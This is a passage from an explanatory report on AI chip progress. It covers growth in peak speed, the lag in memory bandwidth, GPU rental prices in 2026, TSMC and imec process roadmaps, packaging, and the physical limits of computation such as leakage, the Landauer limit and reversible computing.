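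| Comparison | Gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Huang presented it, 2016–2024 | 1,050-fold | 138% | 0.8 years |
| Without skipping zeros | 530-fold | 119% | 0.9 years |
| With 16-bit numbers throughout | 130-fold | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Starting from the first tensor cores in 2017 | 20-fold | 53% | 1.6 years |
| Counting one die instead of two | 10-fold | 39% | 2.1 years |

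The choice of row greatly affects a forecast. Over another eight years, growth of 138 percent a year would give a thousandfold gain, 53 percent a 30-fold gain, and 39 percent a 14-fold gain. Growth of 138 percent would require new savings as large as those from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

Transistor counts explain most of the 20-fold gain since 2017. Nvidia's V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, had 21 billion transistors, and Blackwell has 208 billion (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a tenfold increase. Blackwell has two dies, so transistors per die rose only fivefold in seven years, doubling about every three years, the pace Gelsinger gave for Moore's law. If they had doubled every two years, the total would have risen 23-fold. The remaining factor of two in speed came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Power consumption also rose, from 300 watts to at least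 1,000, so speed per watt improved only about fivefold, or 26 percent a year.

### The lag in memory

A fast chip is useful only if data reach it in time. AI chips keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in separate memory chips and have to fetch them before each use. Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a second limit on speed:

achievable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

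To produce the next word for one user, a typical language model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can fetch about 3.4 trillion 8-bit weights a second, enough for 6.8 trillion operations, or 0.3 percent of its 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion. Serving several users at once raises this share, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. An H100 needs about 290 simultaneous users to reach its peak. A Blackwell Ultra chip with 4-bit weights needs about 470, before counting the other data it must fetch for each user.

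In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth has grown 32 percent a year, so the number of operations a chip must perform on each byte to run at full speed has doubled about every two and a half years. The gap would be wider without high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and places them beside the processor. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the bandwidth of its best data-centre GPU more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. That bandwidth has grown about 27 percent a year since.

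High-bandwidth memory is expensive, so bandwidth per dollar has improved by only about 8 percent a year, which means it doubles every nine years. A task that depends entirely on bandwidth has gained very little from the 41 percent trend. Shorter numbers help here too, since halving their length lets the same bandwidth carry twice as many, but the limit on how short they can get is the same for memory as for arithmetic. From the B200 to the B300, the latest step, 4-bit speed rose by more than half while bandwidth stayed at 8 terabytes a second.

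### Peak speed and achieved speed

Epoch AI and Del Sozzo et al. both use peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications, which real programs rarely reach. Nvidia calculates the peak at the highest clock speed, but a chip under full load can sustain that speed only briefly before it exceeds its power limit. Memory and the connections between chips cause further delays.

Gains in achieved speed can therefore be smaller than gains in peak speed. By Nvidia's own figures, 4-bit arithmetic has three times the peak speed of 8-bit arithmetic on the same hardware, but it made training Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model only 1.9 times as fast.

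Better software can also raise a chip's achieved speed. On MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests, it made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years, according to Dally's 2023 slides. The newer H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been at first. If both maxima come from the same test, the new chip itself contributed a factor of 2.7, compared with a 3.2-fold rise in peak 16-bit speed. Converge Digest reports a similar claim from Nvidia that, since Blackwell chips were released, software alone had doubled the speed at which they run finished models.

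Testing a new chip at launch therefore tends to underestimate its performance, while comparing it with an old chip running old software overestimates the progress in hardware. Peak speed avoids both errors but is a poor guide to how well a particular program will run.

### Prices in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that the hourly price rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August. At $3 instead of $2, each dollar buys a third less computing on the same chip.

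The size of the increase depends on the index and the dates. Silicon Data reported that rents for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 120 percent for the B200, 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, using figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from another data company, Ornn. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives different figures from the same data (111, 143 and 54 percent), perhaps because it confuses the rise with the gap between actual rents and normal depreciation. It also reports that rents for the H100 and B200 fell about 23 percent during the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising. In all these accounts, even old chips cost more to rent than in January.

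Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly list prices on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300. The B300, released three years after the H100, costs 2.1 times as much to rent and has about 2.25 times the peak 16-bit speed. That gives only about 7 percent more peak 16-bit computation per dollar. A customer who can switch from 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 to 4-bit on the B300 gets about 3.5 times as much computation per dollar.

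Purchase prices are harder to observe, but memory, one of the main components, has become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a shortage of memory chips caused by demand from AI data centres. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis's reporting by 2ooks (2026), DDR5, the standard main memory of servers, costs five times as much as it did a year earlier. Nvidia can also charge more when its chips are worth more to customers. On this basis, Lockwood (2026) guesses in *GTC 2026 recap* that the Rubin generation might cost nearly five times as much per watt as its predecessor, Blackwell. If so, buyers would benefit much less from the improvement than the specifications suggest.

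The higher rents don't mean that chip technology got worse, just as the memory glut of the 1990s didn't mean that it had got better. Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices and ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases. But for a developer renting chips on a fixed budget, the higher rents cancelled much of a year's progress, and for some chips more than a full year's.

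## What do chip roadmaps promise?

Rents may fall once supply catches up with demand, but lasting growth in computing power also requires better chips. Manufacturers have announced new chip technologies up to 2029, and researchers have outlined others into the 2040s. In these plans, logic density doubles every seven to ten years and energy efficiency doubles every six or seven years, while the amount of silicon in a package grows much faster.

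A roadmap is a dated list of the technologies an organisation expects to have ready, usually with targets for density, speed and power. Manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung publish theirs a few years ahead, because customers have to start designing chips long before production begins. The research centre imec looks about 15 years ahead and develops the technologies with those manufacturers and their suppliers. A manufacturer's dates are firmer commitments than a research centre's, because a manufacturer that misses a date can lose orders. Chip designers such as Nvidia announce finished products. The industry's joint roadmap was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), succeeded by IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2021), or IRDS, which is intended for "technology assessment only", according to its title page.

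### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC's newest production node, N2, reached volume production in late 2025. The next full step is A14, due in 2028. TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would have more than 20 percent higher logic density than N2 and use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives more exact figures.

| Node and baseline | Production | Density | Power at the same speed | Speed at the same power |
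|---|---|---|---|---|
| A14 against N2 | 2028 | 1.23 times (logic) | 25–30% less | 10–15% more |
| A13 against A14 | 2029 | 1.06 times (logic) | no figure | no figure |
| N2U against N2P | 2028 | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) | 8–10% less | 3–4% more |
| A16 against N2P | 2027 | 1.07–1.10 times (whole chip) | 15–20% less | 8–10% more |
| A12 against A16 | 2029 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

A14 arrives about three years after N2, with 1.23 times the logic density. At that rate, density grows 7 percent a year and doubles every 10 years (3 × ln 2/ln 1.23). By comparison, Intel's density doubled every 33 months before 2013.

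Energy efficiency improves faster. A chip that needs 25 percent less power for the same work does 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as much work per joule, and one that needs 30 percent less does 1.43 times as much. If those gains take three years, efficiency doubles every 7.2 or 5.8 years, respectively. Designers can take some or all of the improvement as speed instead, but taking all of it yields only 3 to 5 percent more speed a year.

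A13 is a copy of A14 with every length shrunk by about 3 percent, which saves 6 percent of the area. From N2 to A13, logic density rises by a factor of 1.23 × 1.06 = 1.30 in four years, which is still a doubling in about ten and a half years. N2U is a similarly small improvement on N2P, which is a refined version of N2. TSMC offers these small steps because redesigning a chip is expensive. A customer who moves from N2 to A14 needs new design tools and new circuit blocks, while one who moves from N2P to N2U can reuse the old ones.

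TSMC now has a separate series for large AI chips, A16 and A12, with a new node every two years. It had scheduled A16 for 2026 but now lists it for 2027. Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, told Tom's Hardware that the process will be ready in 2026 but that volume production depends on customers. TSMC (2026) gives no figures for A12. Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 by as much as A14 does on N2. If so, density would double in about seven years at the rate of that two-year step alone. But A16 is only 7 to 10 percent denser than N2P. If N2P is about as dense as N2, the AI series would become roughly 1.3 times as dense between late 2025 and 2029, which again means a doubling in about ten years.

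TSMC also says that a whole chip becomes 1.2 times as dense with A14, assuming 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue circuits. If these are shares of the area, logic shrinks from 0.5 to 0.41 of the original chip's area, so memory and analogue circuits together have to shrink from 0.5 to 0.43. They would then be about 1.17 times as dense, after years in which memory cells hardly shrank. But the 1.2 is rounded, and if the true figure is 1.16, memory and analogue circuits become only 1.10 times as dense.

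### What imec expects by 2038

Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each contain a logic gate or similar small circuit. Cells in a row have the same height, and their widths are multiples of the gate pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates. The basic unit of area is therefore cell height times gate pitch, and dividing the old unit by the new one gives a good estimate of the rise in logic density. The table uses the dimensions of imec's 2026 roadmap as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter article about the same chart, gives the same dimensions for the first and last nodes.

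| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Wiring tracks per cell | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 3.25 |

The first step, 1.22, nearly matches TSMC's 1.23 for A14. A factor of 3.25 is 1.7 doublings, so density doubles every 7.1 years if N2 dates from 2026 and every 7.6 years if it dates from 2025. But Imec's charts give different dates. Mujtaba reproduces another chart that puts A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and A2, the node after A3, in 2043. Always Be Curious has A2 in 2041. With N2 in 2025 and A3 in 2040, the doubling time is 8.8 years. Mujtaba adds that the years on his chart mark the end of development, which would put production later.

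Most of the gain comes from shorter cells. As imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains, cell height is the number of tracks (parallel wires that fit across the cell) times the distance between wires. Going from six tracks to three doubles the density, which accounts for one of the 1.7 doublings. Reducing the distance between wires from 22 to 16.7 nanometres contributes a factor of 1.32, and the smaller gate pitch a factor of 1.23. Halving the number of tracks again would leave one and a half for all the wiring in a cell, so this source of growth runs out, much like the "cleverness" in Moore's 1975 breakdown.

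The node names are only a rough guide to real chips. Intel's 18A, which belongs to the same generation as N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160, so its unit of area (gate pitch times cell height) is at least 26 percent larger than imec's figure for N2. Imec also revises its targets. In June 2025 it expected a cell height of 90 nanometres for A10, and a year later its roadmap listed 98.

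Denser chips will not necessarily be faster. In imec's simulations of a simple test circuit, A10 needed a new kind of transistor just to match the speed of A14 and N2.

### The transistors in these plans

Logic gates combine two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage at its gate is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. Until recently, the most advanced chips used FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In N2, the channel that carries the current is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, and the gate covers all four sides of each sheet, which reduces leakage. Designers can also make the sheets wide for more current or narrow to save power.

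In a nanosheet cell, the n-type and p-type transistors lie side by side, and the gap between them takes up part of the cell's height. Imec first tried to narrow the gap with a forksheet, which has an insulating wall between the two types. The wall had to be only 8 to 10 nanometres thick and survive most of the later production steps. Imec dropped this version because it would have been too hard to manufacture. In the new version, the wall sits at the edge of the cell, where two neighbouring cells can share it, and can be about 15 nanometres thick. A10 needs this version to keep its speed.

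The next step is to stack the two types of transistor in a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). The gap between them then no longer adds to the cell height, as imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* points out. Mujtaba puts the density gain at 1.6 to 1.8 times. The gain is less than 2 times partly because both transistors still need connections, and the wires to one have to get past the other.

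Manufacturers can build a CFET in two main ways. They can make both layers together on one wafer, but then they have to work on each transistor without damaging the other, which rules out some high-temperature treatments. Or they can bond a second layer of silicon on top and pattern the two layers separately, which requires extremely precise alignment. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* considers the first method the faster route to production and expects CFETs "most likely from A7 onwards". It also lists alternatives for that node, including nanosheets pushed to their limits.

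So far, CFETs exist only in test circuits. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) mentions one from TSMC with about 1,000 transistors. In September 2026 imec reported that a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer had raised the share that worked from 45 to 85 percent. That is good progress for a laboratory, but Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and at 85 percent a circuit with just 20 would work about 4 percent of the time (0.85^20) if failures were independent.

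IBM is more optimistic. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) reports that the company has developed a stacked process with about 666 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as its 2-nanometre process. IBM expects it on the market in about five years, around 2031, which would be two years before imec's date for A7. That wait would be slightly shorter than the one for the 2-nanometre process. IBM announced that technology in 2021, and its Japanese licensee, Rapidus, plans to increase production through 2027.

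Backside power delivery is closer to widespread use. In most chips, electricity enters at the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer shortens the path and leaves more room for signal wires at the front. A16 is essentially N2P with this change, so its figures in the first table roughly show the change's benefit. The move is a one-time gain, although TSMC also plans to shrink the power lines in A12.

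Two-dimensional materials come last, at A2. A transistor with a channel shorter than 10 nanometres leaks unless the channel is also very thin, but current flows poorly through silicon that thin. Certain compounds of metals with sulphur or selenium form layers about 0.7 nanometres thick that still conduct well. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, engineers cannot yet attach low-resistance contacts to these layers or adjust their electrical properties reliably, and the best material for n-type transistors is not the best one for p-type.

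### How earlier roadmaps turned out

Past roadmaps usually named the right technology but gave too early a date. HPCwire reported in the mid-2010s that the ITRS forecast gate-all-around transistors, the family that includes nanosheets, for about 2019. The industry adopted them three to six years later. The table compares this and other plans with what happened or with the latest planned date.

| Technology | Source and date of plan | Planned for | Outcome or latest plan |
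|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | ITRS, mid-2010s | about 2019 | 2022 at Samsung in small volumes, 2025 at Intel and TSMC |
| Intel's 20A node | Intel, by 2023 | 2024 | cancelled; 18A followed in 2025 |
| TSMC's N2 node | TSMC, by 2023 | 2025 | late 2025 |
| TSMC's backside power | TSMC, by 2023 | 2026 | 2027 |
| High-NA printing machines in volume production | imec, 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | 2027–28 at Intel, after 2029 at TSMC |
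| A7 node | imec, 2022 | about 2030 | 2033 |
| CFETs | imec, 2022 | about 2032 | about 2033 |
| Wires 12 to 16 nanometres apart | imec, early 2020s | 2030 | 2038 |
| A2 node | imec, 2023 | 2036 | 2041 |

In the row for CFETs, the real delay so far is probably about a year. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, an account of the 2023 roadmap, says in one passage that CFETs would arrive with A10 in 2028, which would make them five years late already. That date is probably a reporter's mistake. Another passage in the same article places them at A5, and the copy of the roadmap in More Than Moore also shows them only after A7. A year earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* had given a date of about 2032.

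Other long-range dates have slipped much more. In February 2023 imec expected the A2 node by 2036, but in May 2026 the expected date was 2041. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* describes a version that puts A2 in 2039. The 2023 plan assumed a new node every two to two and a half years. On the newer charts, each of the six steps from N2 to A2 takes two and a half years on one and three on the other.

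Roadmaps have also reduced how much shrinkage they promise at a given node, which a forecaster would miss by checking only whether nodes arrive on time. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling*, a set of slides from around 2021, gave the A7 node a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nanometres and a wire pitch of 13 to 15. The current roadmap gives A7 a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and its cell height implies a wire pitch of 17.8. Multiplying the two pitches gives an area about 40 percent larger than the midpoints of the old ranges would. eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* reported a plan for a wire pitch of 12 to 16 nanometres by 2030, a target that has since moved to the A3 node.

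The delay to High-NA machines had more to do with price than with engineering. These machines print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The smallest detail they can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the smallest detail from 13 to 8 nanometres. *20 year roadmap tearing down walls* (Singer, 2022) reports that Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, expected the first machines in 2023 and their use in production three years later. The previous kind had taken about ten years to go from first machine to production. The Dutch manufacturer ASML shipped the first High-NA machine in December 2023, but each costs around $400 million, and TSMC has found ways to make every node through 2029 without them.

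It is reasonable to correct for further delay. If A3 slips by the same five years as A2, to 2043, density doubles every ten years from 2026, which is also TSMC's pace. This is much slower than imec expected in 2020, when its *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape* forecast that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years.

### More silicon in each package

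When More Than Moore asked Zhang whether Moore's law was still alive, he answered "I don't care". Manufacturers can make a processor faster without denser transistors by putting more silicon in it, and TSMC's plans for this are much more ambitious than its plans for density. The company measures packages in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a printing machine can expose at once. In 2026 TSMC makes packages of 5.5 reticles. For 2028 it plans 14 reticles, which is enough for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. For 2029 it plans 40 reticles, just under half the area of a wafer. Package area would grow 2.5-fold in two years and 7.3-fold in three, doubling every 12 to 18 months.

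These plans can slip too. TSMC originally scheduled the 40-reticle system, SoW-X, for 2027. In 2025 it said the system would have 40 times the computing power of its packages at the time. Since 40 reticles is only about seven times the area of a 2026 package, much of that increase would have to come from something other than area.

Larger packages also need more power. Suppose a package grows 2.5-fold in two years while logic density and energy efficiency improve at the rates implied by A14, and each transistor runs at the same speed. The package then does about 2.9 times as much work but uses 2.3 to 2.4 times as much power, so work per joule rises by only 21 to 27 percent. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply could increase its computing output by no more than that, however large the packages became.

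Nvidia's roadmap combines larger packages with changes in design. In March 2025, the company announced a peak 4-bit speed of 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin, due in 2026, and 100,000 trillion for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Rubin would be more than three times as fast as Blackwell Ultra with the same number of large dies, a far bigger gain than one step in density could provide. Rubin Ultra would double the speed again by joining four dies instead of two, leaving the speed per die unchanged. Nvidia said that a full rack of Rubin Ultra chips would draw 600 kilowatts. The roadmap supports the view that products can improve much faster than transistors, at least for a few generations. However, these are peak speeds at very low precision, and part of the gain comes from using more silicon.

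The cost is harder to estimate, because none of these roadmaps includes prices. As with Blackwell's second die, extra silicon does not by itself improve price-performance. Imec hopes to save money by splitting a processor into layers, using the most expensive process only for the densest logic and making the memory and power circuits on older, cheaper ones. The Star's *Top semiconductor lab imec eyes 'programmable' AI chips, CEO says* (2025) notes that TSMC's A14 and Intel's 18A-PT will both support this stacking. However, stacked layers are harder to cool. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects future processors to need better cooling and more elaborate power circuits inside the package, both of which raise the cost.

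Packaging could help more with the lag in memory. Always Be Curious reports that, on imec's chart, the bandwidth of memory built into the base layer beneath the processor rises from 0.01 terabytes a second per square millimetre at A14 to 2 at A2. That is a 200-fold increase between 2028 and 2041, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The memory's capacity per unit of area grows only 7.5-fold between N2 and A2, doubling about every five years, so most of a large AI model's weights would still have to be stored elsewhere.

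## How far away are the physical limits?

The longest of these roadmaps end in the early 2040s, and physics leaves room for improvement beyond them. How much depends on which features of today's computers we assume will remain. Ordinary silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the best AI chip of 2023, although 40 or 1,000 times would not be surprising. Any computer that erases information must use a minimum amount of energy to do so, and today's switches use somewhat less than a million times that minimum. Quantum mechanics would allow a kilogram of matter to calculate roughly 10^35 times as fast as a current chip, but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

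### What limits silicon transistors

A transistor that is off has to block current, and this gets harder as it shrinks. An electron behaves partly like a wave, and the wave fades gradually inside a barrier instead of stopping at its surface. If the barrier is thin, the electron sometimes appears on the far side without having had the energy to climb over. Physicists call this tunnelling, and its probability is roughly:

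e^(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

Here d is the barrier's thickness, φ is the energy the electron lacks, m is its effective mass in the material and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With plausible values for silicon (φ of 0.4 electronvolts and an effective mass one-fifth that of a free electron), each nanometre removed from the barrier raises tunnelling about 18-fold, because d is in the exponent. Shortening the channel from 10 to 5 nanometres raises it by a factor of about two million. 24 Канал's *Основа наших технологий* says this leakage becomes a serious problem at around 10 nanometres. This helps to explain why imec's roadmap reduces the gate pitch so little.

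Heat causes a second kind of leakage, because it gives some electrons enough energy to go over the barrier. Their share falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Changing the gate voltage by V changes the barrier by at most qV, where q is the electron's charge. To cut the current tenfold, the voltage therefore has to change by at least:

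V = (kT/q) × ln 10

This is 60 millivolts at 300 kelvin (27°C), and the good transistor described earlier, at 70 millivolts, is already close. Making transistors smaller does not help, since the formula depends only on temperature and constants of nature. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an estimate that a practical chip needs 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 to deliver enough current, or 0.5 volts in total. (CMOS is the standard kind of chip, which pairs n-type and p-type transistors.) Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering it to 0.5 volts would save only about half the energy.

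Thinner wires carry signals more slowly. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its former size, a wire's cross-section halves, so a wire of a given length has twice the resistance. Its capacitance stays about the same. Ho and colleagues found a constant value of 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. The delay along a wire is proportional to resistance times capacitance, so a signal crossing the whole chip takes about twice as long with each generation unless designers add amplifiers or use thicker wires. Copper also conducts less well in very narrow wires, because electrons collide with the sides.

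All this energy ends up as heat. Nvidia's H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres, more than ten times as much per unit of area as a typical kitchen hotplate. Nanosheet transistors are harder to cool because, according to 24 Канал, the vibrations that carry heat through silicon scatter at the many surfaces of the thin sheets. The acceptable amount of heat depends on the product. The National Academies noted in 2011 that a phone has to stay within a few watts because people do not want to hold a hot one.

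Engineers can often get around limits like these. In the mid-2000s, the insulating layer under the gate was so thin, about 1.2 nanometres, that a lot of current leaked through it by tunnelling. Intel replaced it in 2007 with a hafnium compound that worked equally well in a thicker layer. The 60-millivolt slope is harder to avoid, because it applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier.

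### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit. The argument, as MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) explains, comes down to counting states. A stored bit is a physical object with many possible microscopic arrangements, half of which represent 0 and half 1. To erase the bit, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before, which halves the number of possible arrangements. The entropy of an object with W equally likely arrangements is k ln W, so the bit's entropy falls by:

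k ln W − k ln(W/2) = k ln 2

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least this much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T is at least k ln 2, and:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit holds for any device, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the device is built. It also applies to most logic gates, because they lose information about their inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

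A real switch needs far more energy than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, partly because of thermal noise. The chance that noise pushes a bit over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. If E were kT ln 2, that chance would be one half and the bit would be useless. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors and each is exposed to a billion attempts a second. Limiting the chip to one error a year requires a barrier of about 63kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 90 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips turn that energy into heat every time a transistor switches.

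Wires need even more energy. Charging and discharging a wire releases heat equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor it switches. At 0.7 volts, a wire of that length uses 8,200 times the Landauer limit, and a wire one millimetre long uses 34 million times.

### How much more efficient could silicon chips become?

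Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the most operations per joule that a CMOS chip could ever perform. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, which needs the least energy, and added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat released each time a transistor switches, N is the number of switches per operation (they assumed one wire for each), C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range.

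| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads (today's value) |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The best case of 30 switches assumes a minimal 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch at any moment. The worst case adds ten times as much circuitry to control the multiplier and assumes everything switches. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because the lowest leakage currents researchers think possible would add very little.

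They then drew random values from these ranges many times, sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the limit for 4-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an ideal operation is proportional to the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Under that assumption, the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The range within one standard deviation of this estimate is 41 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, and the range within two is 8 to about 5,200 times.

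Chips on sale in 2026 are not much closer to the limit. The 1,400-watt version of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs 1.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, only a quarter more than the H100 of three years earlier, so the gap is still about 160-fold. At 4 bits it performs 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and the gap is about 440-fold. The gap is larger at 4 bits because going from 16 bits to 4 makes the chip only six times as efficient, whereas Ho and colleagues assume it would make an ideal chip 16 times as efficient. If Rubin reaches its announced 4-bit speed and draws about 2,000 watts, its 4-bit gap will be about 190-fold.

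The estimate is probably optimistic for whole programs, because it counts only the wires in the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy of fetching numbers from separate memory chips. Ho and colleagues put that energy at about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 4-bit number takes as much energy as 94,000 operations at the estimated limit. Unless memory improves too, programs will fall far short of the limit. The estimate also excludes analogue chips, optical connections and computers that recover their energy.

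### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information. A reversible computer uses gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, but intermediate results accumulate in its memory, and the limit would apply to erasing them. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that the computer can instead copy out the answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle this can make energy use as low as one likes, but the machine needs more steps and more memory.

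The electrical version of this idea is to switch gradually. Connecting a wire suddenly to its full voltage turns ½CV² into heat. Raising the voltage steadily over a time τ, much longer than resistance times capacitance, produces only about:

heat = (RC/τ) × CV²

If τ is 20 times RC, the heat is a tenth of what sudden charging produces, and making τ ten times longer cuts it tenfold again. But with slower switching, a designer needs more circuits to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying ten slow chips to save most of that $3,000 would make no sense at those prices. Reversible computing would become attractive if hardware were much cheaper or electricity much scarcer.

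Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, points out that the Landauer limit assumes infinitely slow operation, so a computer that works at a useful speed must use more energy than that. Two recent experiments show how much progress researchers have made in controlling these losses, though neither involved a reversible processor.

Chip.pl's *Przez dekady godziliśmy się na gorące komputery* (2026) describes work at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory with a liquid crystal, whose molecules turn under a voltage. The researchers used an algorithm to search for the voltage curve that wasted the least energy. The best curve rose quickly, slowed down near the point where the molecules turn, and then sped up again. It wasted about a third as much energy as a steady rise. The result supports the idea that wasted energy depends on how a device switches as well as how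 fast, but a liquid crystal is very different from a transistor. The researchers next want to try ferroelectric devices, which are closer to real computer memory.

Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem stored a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film. They estimate that it could work at about five times the Landauer limit. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* explains why the figure is uncertain. The team measured losses while rocking the whirlpool back and forth, then used simulations to estimate the energy a real erasure would take. One of the three referees recommended against publication, partly because the team inferred the work done instead of measuring it. The estimate is for 150,000 cycles a second, about 12,000 times slower than an H100.

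The film also has to be kept at 4.2 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin. With the refrigerator's energy included, the bit would use at least five times the room-temperature limit. Cooling a computer cannot get around Landauer's limit, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

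### The limits for any kind of matter

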